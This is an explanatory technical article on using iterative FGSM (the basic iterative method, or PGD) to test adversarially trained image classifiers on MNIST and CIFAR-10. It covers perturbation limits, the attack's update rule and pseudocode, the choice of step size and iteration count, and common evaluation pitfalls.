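# Iterative FGSM as a test of adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

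## What adversarial training claims and how the claim is measured

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, to resist small changes chosen to make it err. The developer alters the training pictures with an attack, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on the altered pictures. Much of the early work used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and takes one step, both to alter the training pictures and to test the finished model. Models trained this way often scored well on that test but failed when a tester repeated the step many times at a smaller size, an attack known as iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) or the basic iterative method. Testers can therefore use I-FGSM to check, with little compute, whether the training worked.

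Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. The name dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that such inputs could easily mislead deep networks for image classification. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists adversarial training as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient. The other two are randomised smoothing, which takes the most likely prediction under random noise, and formal verification. Adversarial training requires extra computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The taxonomy also describes how researchers have repeatedly published defences after weak tests, only for stronger attacks to break them.

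### The images, the loss and the attacker

MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of ten kinds of object, 32 by 32 pixels each, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A classifier receives an MNIST image as a list of 784 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072, because each CIFAR-10 pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Both datasets are widely used, including in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015).

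The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ classifies an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

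A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's inner workings. It may only be able to send the model images and read its answers, or it may build adversarial examples on a different model and hope that they carry over. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends testing under white-box conditions, following the old security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but the converse does not hold. FGSM and its iterative version are white-box attacks, and in the form considered here any wrong answer counts as a success.

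### How much a pixel may change

Without a limit on the changes, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. The standard limit, epsilon, is the most the attacker may raise or lower any pixel value, and the attacker may change every pixel by that amount at once. If $\delta$ is the list of changes, this means $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$ for every $i$, also written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$.

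Epsilon is reported in two units, and confusing them ruins a test. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but most code divides these by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set epsilon to 0.3 on MNIST, using the 0 to 1 scale, and to 8 on CIFAR-10, using the 0 to 255 scale. The CIFAR-10 limit, which is still the usual one, is 8/255 or about 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale, so an attacker can change each pixel almost ten times as much on MNIST.

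The limit can be larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that an MNIST pixel is nearly always either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit after a large change to every pixel. The paper uses an epsilon of 0.25 for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.2 already makes most images unrecognisable, according to Carlini and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, but they had first rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their 0.1 is not equivalent to 25.5/255.

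Real attackers do not obey a per-pixel limit, and Carlini and colleagues call this way of modelling them highly limited. However, it makes the question precise. They add that a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Robust accuracy is a worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly when nobody has touched them. Robust accuracy is stricter. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, define it as the share of images that the model gets right to begin with and goes on getting right under every allowed change. Writing $c(x)$ for the predicted class and $N$ for the number of test images,

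$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : c(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

The claim is hard to measure because it covers all allowed versions of an image. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number settings, so one image has roughly $10^{3780}$ allowed versions, too many to test. Random sampling does not help much, because the versions that cause errors may be very rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

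Testers run an attack, which searches for an altered version of each image that the model misclassifies. Suppose a model classifies 9,900 of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly, and the attack changes its answer on 1,000 of those. The tester reports 89% accuracy under attack. Anyone can confirm the 1,000 failures by running the model on the altered images, but the other 8,900 images count as correct only because this attack failed on them. A better attack might succeed on some or all of them, so the true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 0% and 89%.

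The same reasoning holds for any attack on any model, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. How tight the bound is depends on how well the attack searches. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark for defended models, warns that a poor choice of step size or number of iterations can make a model look more robust than it is. Some methods prove a lower bound, but they require a lot of computation and their bounds are typically much looser.

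### FGSM, from a straight-line approximation

An ideal attacker would find the allowed $\delta$ that makes $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible. For a neural network that function is far too irregular to maximise exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with its straight-line approximation at the original image. Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel rises. For small changes,

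$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The first term on the right is fixed, so only the sum matters, and the limit applies to each pixel separately. The attacker can therefore treat the pixels one at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $\delta_i = +\epsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $\delta_i = -\epsilon$. Both cases together are

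$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

and this is FGSM. The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Lyu and colleagues reach the same formula as a special case of a wider family, in which other ways of limiting the total change lead to other best steps.

The sum also explains why tiny changes can do so much harm. Each pixel contributes little, but an MNIST image has 784 of them, and FGSM changes every one in the damaging direction. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the straight line is exact, so FGSM finds the true worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM at 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

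This guarantee does not hold for deep networks. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and uses it to move every pixel by the full epsilon. If the loss surface curves along the way, the step may end at an image the network still classifies correctly, even though a nearby image would fool it. The larger epsilon is, the more the attack relies on the loss being close to linear. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that FGSM was meant to demonstrate how linear neural networks are and was never intended as a strong test of robustness.

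### Training as a minimum over a maximum

What adversarial training aims at has a compact statement. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the developer looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the allowed version of each image with the highest loss, and the outer minimum represents the developer's choice of weights that keep this loss low. If the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the model gives the correct class a probability above one half under every allowed change, so no attacker within the limit can make the model misclassify that image.

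Finding the inner maximum is difficult and takes a lot of computation, and the developer would have to do it again for every image at every update. One-step training uses the FGSM image instead, which requires one extra gradient per image. According to Lyu and colleagues, this roughly doubles training time.

But the FGSM image is only one of the allowed images, so its loss can never exceed the inner maximum and may fall well short of it. One-step training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Reducing an upper bound would limit the worst-case loss too, but a lower bound can fall almost to zero while the worst-case loss stays as high as before. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a model optimising a tractable surrogate in place of the true risk. Gradient masking, in which the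 model's gradients no longer point to the changes that would fool it, is one way this can happen.

### The first MNIST result

Goodfellow and colleagues tried one-step training on MNIST with a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Their training loss was the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of those images, which they recomputed as the weights changed. At an epsilon of 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples without adversarial training and 17.9% with it. Error on clean images also fell slightly, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78% over five runs.

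The improvement may not be due to training alone, because the adversarially trained network was also much larger than the original, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240. However, control networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, so the improvement depended on something specific to the FGSM images.

The test used the same attack as the training, so it may not have measured robustness. Carlini and colleagues warn that this is likely to overestimate robustness, because a model can fit itself to one particular attack. The 2014 results contain a small sign of this. The adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples built from its own gradients and 19.6% of those built on the original network, so the attacker with full knowledge of the model did worse than one working from a different model. A white-box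 attacker can also use examples built on another model, so the worst-case error was at least 19.6%, though the results don't show how much higher it could be. The 2014 paper described the model only as "somewhat resistant".

### An accuracy that cannot be right

In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) proposed their own min-max formulation and trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a single ascent step for the inner maximum. They first collected adversarial examples that fooled an ordinary network every time. The retrained networks classified up to 80% of these correctly on MNIST and up to 65% on CIFAR-10, but the examples had been made to fool the original network. To test whether an attacker could make new examples against the retrained networks, Shaham et al. used only FGSM, at a range of epsilons.

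Mądry and colleagues picked out one of the resulting figures, an accuracy of 70% at an epsilon of 0.7. On a scale from 0 to 1, every pixel is within 0.5 of middle grey, so an attacker with an epsilon of 0.5 or more can turn every test image into the same uniform grey rectangle. The classifier then gives every image the same label, which is correct only for the images from that class, about a tenth of them.

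At a perturbation limit of 0.7, the attacker can turn any test image into any picture whose pixels all lie between 0.3 and 0.7, including faint but legible pictures of other digits. If the classifier gives two of those pictures different labels, at least one of the labels is wrong for each test image. The attacker can always choose the picture with the wrong label, so robust accuracy is zero. If the classifier gives all of those pictures the same label, robust accuracy is at most that class's share of the test set. A figure of 70% is therefore at least about 60 points too high.

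FGSM did not reveal this because it pushes each pixel the full 0.7 up or down, or as far as the scale permits, and so never stops at grey. The objection is decisive for MNIST on its usual scale, but it requires pixel values between 0 and 1. Mądry and colleagues do not say which dataset the 70% belongs to, and Shaham and colleagues had preprocessed their CIFAR-10 images, for which a change of 0.7 might mean something else.

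No such shortcut exists at 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10. People can still recognise the pictures at those limits, so high robust accuracy is possible, and a tester who doubts an FGSM score has to find altered images that the model misclassifies. The simplest way to look for them is to take a smaller step and compute the gradient again.

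## The iterative attack, step by step

The iterative attack replaces FGSM's one long step with many short ones and computes a new gradient before each. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced it as a straightforward extension of FGSM.

### The update rule

The attacker starts from the original image and applies the same update again and again:

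$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the altered image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size, the distance each pixel moves in one step.

The attacker first computes the gradient at the current image $x^{(t)}$, not at the original one. As the image changes, the gradient for some pixels changes sign, and the attacker can then change those pixel values in the opposite direction. FGSM can't make this correction because it computes the gradient only once.

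Next, the attacker keeps only the sign of each pixel's slope and moves the pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction. The reasoning is the same as for FGSM, but the loss now only has to be nearly linear over a distance of $\alpha$ rather than the whole of epsilon. Taking the sign also lets a tiny gradient move the image as far as a large one, which matters because a model that is nearly certain of the correct class has very small gradients. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues re-examined a CIFAR-10 defence whose developers had tested it with an iterative attack that left out the sign. The defence kept 77% accuracy on 100 images under that attack. When Pintor and colleagues restored the sign and raised the number of steps from 50 to 100, accuracy fell to 1%, though the extra steps may account for part of the drop.

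Clipping then brings every pixel back into its allowed range. With pixel values from 0 to 1, and writing $x'_i$ for the value of pixel $i$ after the step, the clipped value is

$$\min\big\{1,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; x'_i\}\big\}.$$

With an epsilon of 8/255, a pixel stored as 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and a pixel stored as 3 can end anywhere from 0 to 11. These limits are always set around the original image. If a tester clipped around the previous image instead, the limits would shift at each step and the total change could grow far beyond epsilon.

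*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines clipping by epsilon alone, so a tester who copies that definition also has to clip pixels to the valid range of 0 to 1. Omitting this step would do the most harm on MNIST, where the background pixels are at or near 0. With an epsilon of 0.3, the attack could lower them to -0.3, which is impossible in a real image, and it would find errors that do not count.

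The attacker repeats this $k$ times. In their experiments, Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step on the 0 to 255 scale, so that a file could store every intermediate image. They chose just enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of its range, for example 10 steps at an epsilon of 8.

### Pseudocode and cost

In code the attack takes a few lines:

```
x_adv = x
repeat k times:
    g     = gradient of L(theta, x_adv, y) with respect to x_adv
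    x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(g)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - epsilon, x + epsilon)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
return x_adv
```

With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = \epsilon$, the iterative attack is the same as FGSM, so the tester can check the code by confirming that the two attacks produce identical images.

This check is worthwhile because printed formulas contain errors. Mądry and colleagues write the gradient in their multi-step formula at $x$ instead of at the current image. Taken literally, each pixel would move in the same direction at every step, and the attack would end at the FGSM image once $k\alpha$ reached epsilon. They must mean the current image, since they call the multi-step attack more powerful than FGSM. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which describes a widely used software package for such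 attacks, leaves the sign function out of its FGSM formula.

Each step takes one forward pass, which computes the model's prediction and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. FGSM requires one of each and I-FGSM requires $k$ of each, plus a last forward pass to classify the final image. Twenty steps on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images require 200,000 passes in each direction, about as many as four rounds of ordinary training on the 50,000 training images. At 1,000 steps, which Doldo and colleagues cite as the long-standing recommendation, the test takes about as much computation as 200 rounds of training.

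### A worked example with one pixel

One pixel is enough to show how the two attacks differ. Suppose that changing the pixel by $u$ raises the loss by

$$J(u) = u - 1.5u^2,$$

that epsilon is 1, and that the model gives a wrong answer whenever $J$ exceeds 0.15. The slope of $J$ is $1 - 3u$. The loss therefore rises until $u = 1/3$, where $J$ is about 0.167, and falls after that. The model errs only when $u$ lies between about 0.228 and 0.439, roughly a tenth of the allowed range from -1 to 1.

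At the start $u$ is 0 and the slope is 1. FGSM steps straight to $u = 1$, where a linear approximation gives a rise of 1. The true value is $J(1) = -0.5$, which is lower than the loss for the original image, so the attack fails. The gradient at the start pointed the right way, but the loss curves and the step was too long. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.3 would have succeeded. Any image within 0.3 of the original is also within 1, so that success would have counted at the larger limit too.

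With $\alpha = 0.25$, I-FGSM reaches $u = 0.25$ after one step, where the model's prediction is wrong. The slope there is still positive, so the second step moves to 0.5, past the peak. The slope at 0.5 is negative, so the third step returns to 0.25, and the pixel keeps alternating between these two values until the attack ends. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the pixel rises more slowly and then alternates between 0.3 and 0.4.

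| Step | $u$ with $\alpha = 0.25$ | $J$ | Model errs? | $u$ with $\alpha = 0.1$ | $J$ | Model errs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.156 | yes | 0.1 | 0.085 | no |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | no | 0.2 | 0.140 | no |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.156 | yes | 0.3 | 0.165 | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | no | 0.4 | 0.160 | yes |

The pixel alternates because each update uses only the sign of the gradient. The pixel moves by the full $\alpha$ even where the loss is nearly flat, so it steps over the peak instead of settling on it. With a smaller $\alpha$ it stays closer to the peak but needs more steps to get there, three in this example instead of one.

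With an $\alpha$ of 0.25, the result also depends on when the attack stops. A tester who looks only at the last image would report a success after three steps and a failure after four, even though the image from step three had fooled the model.

The same alternation occurs on real images. Doldo and colleagues ran a fixed-step attack from the original image on defended models and often saw it fall into a cycle, returning to an earlier image and then repeating the same moves. On one CIFAR-10 model, an attack began alternating between two images after 845 steps. All the cycles they saw lay on the edge of the allowed range, while the cycle in the one-pixel example lies in the interior. The two cases can still be similar, because an image is on the edge as soon as one of its 3,072 values reaches its limit, and the other values can still alternate inside their ranges.

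An attack that has entered a cycle only repeats images it has already tried, so the tester can stop it. Doldo and colleagues cut the number of steps by 46% to 96% this way on three CIFAR-10 models, with at most 1,000 steps per image, and measured exactly the same accuracy. The method requires the gradient at a given image to be the same every time, so it does not work for models that add random noise to their computations.

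### Which image to keep

The pseudocode above returns the last image, which is the simplest choice but has the flaw shown in the example. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD attacks in the four most widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) all returned the last image, even when an earlier image had fooled the model and the last one did not. They call this a silent success.

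How often silent successes occur depends on the model. Pintor and colleagues found them for 23% and 33% of the images they attacked on two defences with noisy gradients, but found none on an undefended model or an ordinary adversarially trained one. Keeping the last image may therefore do little harm on some models, but the tester does not know in advance which ones.

A tester who only wants to measure accuracy can stop at the first success. The forward pass for the next gradient also gives the model's prediction for the current image, so checking for success takes no extra computation until the final step. Stopping early saves a lot of computation on images where the attack succeeds. In CIFAR-10 tests by Doldo and colleagues, those images took a median of three steps and an average of three to five. The libraries they looked at did not check for success along the way and would have run all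 1,000 steps on each image.

The third option is to run all the steps and keep the best image. This is useful when the tester also wants to know how high the loss can go. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version of PGD that returns the change with the highest loss. However, the image with the highest loss does not always fool the model. Suppose a model with three classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 on one image and the other two classes 0.30 and 0.25. The model is right, with a loss of 0.80. On another image it gives the correct class 0.48 and one wrong class 0.50, so its answer is wrong even though the loss is only 0.73. A safer rule is to prefer any image that fools the model to any that does not, and to use the loss only to choose between images with the same outcome.

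The attack benchmark in *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) avoids relying on the libraries here by wrapping the model in code that checks every image the attack tries and saves the best one, whatever the attack returns. Other implementation details can matter just as much. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary of the benchmark, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that one iterative attack with an adaptive step size scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, on a scale where 100% means matching the best attack they had. The weaker version restarted the attack five times by default, which used up its computation budget.

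### One attack under several names

The attack has several names, which all refer to the same update rule. Kurakin and colleagues call it the basic iterative method, which other researchers shorten to BIM, and label it "iter. basic" in their second paper. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, also gives the names Iterative FGSM and I-FGSM, and iter_FGSM is another spelling. Mądry and colleagues write FGSM$^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps.

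Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a broader term from optimisation theory for taking a step along the gradient and then projecting, which means replacing the result with the nearest allowed point. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives this general form, in which the step follows the gradient itself rather than its sign. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, clipping produces the nearest allowed image, so I-FGSM is a special case with the sign added. Mądry and colleagues describe FGSM$^k$ as essentially PGD on the negative loss. Lowering the negative loss raises the loss, which is why the attack has "descent" in its name.

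In work on adversarial examples, PGD usually means I-FGSM started from a random point within the allowed range instead of from the original image. The cleverhans library offers BIM and PGD as separate attacks with much the same settings, but PGD has an extra option for the random start. With that option off, the two attacks are the same.

Papers do not use the name "PGD" consistently, though. Doldo and colleagues start their PGD from the original image, so their attack is I-FGSM under another name. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses a random start and 20 steps. For its robustness test, it runs the attack three times from different starting points and keeps the worst result for each image. Readers therefore cannot tell from a label such as "PGD-20" where the attack started or how many times the tester ran it.

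### Aiming at the least likely class

I-FGSM pushes the model away from the correct answer without choosing a wrong one. Kurakin and colleagues also describe a version with a target. The attacker runs the model on the original image, finds the class with the lowest probability, $y_{LL}$, and then takes steps that lower the loss for that class:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^{(t)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y_{LL})\big)\Big\}.$$

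The minus sign is there because lowering the loss for $y_{LL}$ raises the probability of that class. The target stays the same throughout the attack.

Kurakin and colleagues designed this version for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them similar. There, the plain attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, while the least likely class is usually quite different, such as an aeroplane. They considered the plain attack sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten distinct classes each.

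The targeted version can still be useful as a second attack on these datasets. If any wrong answer counts as a success, the tester should record whether the model's answer is wrong, not whether it matches the target. For example, an attack meant to make the model classify a 4 as a 0 also succeeds if the model classifies it as a 9.

### The ImageNet comparison of 2016

Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier, using all 50,000 validation images and epsilons from 2 to 128 on the 0 to 255 scale. FGSM halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest epsilon. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to an epsilon of 32 and fell almost to zero at 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either. The basic iterative attack was stronger than FGSM below an epsilon of 48 but stopped improving beyond that.

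The one-pixel example suggests a reason. If a pixel alternates around a peak inside its range, widening the range has no effect on it, whereas FGSM always moves the pixel to the edge, so a wide enough range destroys the picture. Kurakin and colleagues observed that the iterative attacks did not always end on the edge. The figure of 48 comes from this model and these photographs and should not be applied to MNIST, where the usual limit of 0.3 corresponds to about 77 on the same scale.

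The basic iterative attack was only modestly stronger than FGSM. According to the second paper by Kurakin and colleagues, the undefended model classified 78.3% of clean images correctly. FGSM reduced its accuracy to between 31% and 37% for epsilons from 2 to 32. The basic iterative attack reduced it to 31.4% at an epsilon of 2 and 25.9% at 16. The least-likely-class version, with the same step size and number of steps, reduced it to 23.3% at 2 and only 0.7% at 16. The model's robust accuracy at 16 was therefore at most 0.7%, and the basic iterative attack overestimated it by at least 25 points, even though the model was undefended.

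The iterative images were also more likely to stop fooling the model once photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. Among images chosen because the attack had clearly worked at an epsilon of 16, the model correctly classified photographs of 5% of the FGSM images and 60% of the basic iterative ones. Each percentage comes from about a hundred images. This weakness matters for attacks on cameras, but not for a test that feeds the altered pixels straight to the model.

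Later tests with more steps have shown a clearer difference between the two attacks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues ran 33 implementations of attacks with a per-pixel limit on five CIFAR-10 models, four of them defended, and scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest successful change that any attack had found. The Foolbox version of BIM came third with 94.6%. FGSM scored 62.9%, among the five worst, even though the benchmark tried it at a series of epsilons so that it could succeed with a shorter step. BIM used far more computation, about 990 gradients per image compared with 20 for FGSM.

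## Choosing the step size and the number of iterations

An iterative attack has two settings that FGSM lacks, the step size $\alpha$ and the number of iterations $k$. If the tester sets them badly, the attack can be weaker than FGSM and the model will look more robust than it is. Simple arithmetic rules out the worst settings, but the tester still has to try several values on the model under test.

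### How far a pixel can travel

In $k$ steps of size $\alpha$, a pixel can move at most $k\alpha$ from where it started. This distance is the maximum travel. An attack that starts from the original image can use the whole of epsilon only if

$$k\alpha \ge \epsilon.$$

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) defines I-FGSM as taking $k$ steps of at least $\epsilon/k$ each, so that together they can cover the full distance $\epsilon$.

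If the step size multiplied by the number of steps is less than epsilon, the attack searches a smaller range than the tester intended. Ten steps of 0.01 on MNIST change no pixel by more than 0.1, so the tester has measured accuracy at an epsilon of 0.1, even if they report it as 0.3. That accuracy is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy at 0.3, but the bound may be very loose.

A random start, as in PGD, requires more travel, because a pixel may start at one end of its range and have to move $2\epsilon$ to reach the other. If the starting points are spread evenly and the travel is only $\epsilon$, a pixel cannot reach a given edge from half of them.

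Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST model with 40 steps of 0.01 from a random start. These steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the allowed range at an epsilon of 0.3 is 0.6 wide, so a pixel can reach a given edge of the range from only two thirds of the starting points. With 100 steps of the same size, a pixel can move by up to 1.0, which is more than enough to reach either edge from any starting point.

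This shortfall affects few MNIST pixels, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A background pixel at 0 can only move between 0 and 0.3, and 40 steps are enough to cross that range. Only pixels that start between 0.1 and 0.9 have a range wider than 0.4, and most of these lie along the edges of pen strokes. Going from 40 to 100 steps lowered the model's accuracy by 1.4 points, but the 60 extra gradients could explain this drop as well as the greater distance pixels could move.

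### When travel equals epsilon exactly

A step size of $\epsilon/k$ only just meets the condition. When the attack starts from the original image, a pixel reaches its limit only if it moves in the same direction at every step. If $k$ is 10 and the sign of a pixel's gradient flips for a single step, the pixel takes nine steps one way and one step back, and ends $0.8\epsilon$ from its original value. If it takes three steps up and then seven down, it ends only $0.4\epsilon$ below its original value.

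When the step size times the number of iterations equals epsilon, iterative FGSM can only partly correct FGSM's wrong directions. Its first step uses the same gradient as FGSM, so a pixel that keeps moving in its first direction ends exactly where FGSM would have put it. A pixel that reverses after the first step has too few steps left to end a full epsilon away in the opposite direction.

Running more steps than the direct path requires lets a pixel recover from steps in the wrong direction. A pixel that takes $m$ wrong steps needs $2m$ additional steps, $m$ for the detour and $m$ to return. With 10 steps of $\epsilon/4$, the direct path to the limit takes four steps, so a pixel can begin with three wrong steps and still reach the limit.

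Researchers still use a travel (step size times number of steps) of exactly epsilon. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026), which tests classifiers of MRI scans at an epsilon of 0.03, uses 10 steps of 0.003 for many of its results. It also tries 20 steps of 0.0075, a travel of five times epsilon. Under black-box attack, it reports the largest falls in accuracy at that step size for two of its models. The two settings differ in both step size and number of steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of travel.

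### Settings in use

With their step of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, Kurakin and colleagues used a rule of thumb for the number of iterations:

$$k = \min(\epsilon + 4,\; 1.25\,\epsilon).$$

The formula gives 5 iterations for an epsilon of 4, 10 for 8 and 20 for 16. Above 16, it always gives only four more steps than a pixel needs to reach its limit directly. An epsilon of 0.3 on MNIST equals 76.5 on this scale, which gives about 80 iterations. A pixel can then travel only 1.05 times epsilon in total, so it can no longer reach its limit if its first two steps are in the wrong direction. Kurakin and colleagues kept epsilon at 16 or below in most of their experiments, so they rarely used the formula above that value.

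A common choice today is $\alpha = 2.5\,\epsilon/k$, which lets a pixel travel a total of $2.5\,\epsilon$ for any number of steps. Since a pixel's allowed range is $2\epsilon$ wide, it can cross the whole range from any starting point and still have a fifth of its travel left for changes of direction. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses this step size with 10 steps on ImageNet and calls it conventional, but explains it differently, saying that the steps overshoot slightly so that clipping takes effect at every step. That is not quite right for an attack that starts from the original image, because each step moves a pixel by $\epsilon/4$, so it needs four steps to reach its limit.

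The Torchattacks library uses the same ratio by default, with 10 steps of 2/255 at an epsilon of 8/255. The usage example in its documentation keeps the random start but sets the step to 1/255. This halves the total distance the attack can move each pixel to 1.25 times epsilon, which is too little to cross the allowed range of 2 times epsilon.

Another problem arises when a tester varies epsilon but keeps the step size and number of steps fixed. In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) ran the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10 with 10 steps of 1/255 at epsilons of 3/255, 6/255 and 9/255. The total distance the steps can cover falls from 3.33 times epsilon at the smallest epsilon to 1.11 times at the largest, so the attack has less room for corrections as epsilon grows. On MNIST they used 10 steps of 0.1 at epsilons from 0.1 to 0.3. When epsilon is 0.1, a single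 step covers all of it, so each pixel can only jump between its original value and the two ends of its allowed range.

| Source | Dataset | Epsilon | Step size | Iterations | Start | Travel ÷ epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | original | 1.25 |
| Same formula applied to MNIST | MNIST | 0.3 | 1/255 | 80 | original | 1.05 |
| Yu and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 | original | 3.33 |
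| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 9/255 | 1/255 | 10 | original | 1.11 |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | random | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 100 | random | 3.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | random | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | random | 5 |
| Torchattacks default | any | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | random | 2.5 |
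| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 and 0.2 | epsilon/4 | 20 | random | 5 |
| Doldo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | epsilon/4 | up to 1,000 | original | up to 250 |

An attack from the original image needs a value of at least 1 in the last column, and an attack from a random start needs at least 2 to be sure of crossing the range. The 40-step attack on MNIST and the 7-step attack on CIFAR-10 both use a random start and are below 2. Mądry and colleagues used both attacks for training as well as testing, and in training the computation for each extra step is repeated for every batch.

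### Finer steps at the same travel

The number of steps matters even when the total step length is fixed, because an attack with more steps computes more gradients. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense*, varied the number of iterations $N$ and set the step size to $\epsilon/N$, so that the total step length always equalled epsilon. They used an epsilon of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. On each dataset they trained one classifier on clean images, one on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, and two on mixtures of clean and I-FGSM images, one using 10 iterations and the other 30.

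The accuracy of the clean-trained and FGSM-trained classifiers fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, once the number of iterations $N$ exceeded 4. For the iteratively trained classifiers, accuracy levelled off at about 5 iterations on MNIST and 10 on Fashion-MNIST. Liu and colleagues concluded that very small steps add little.

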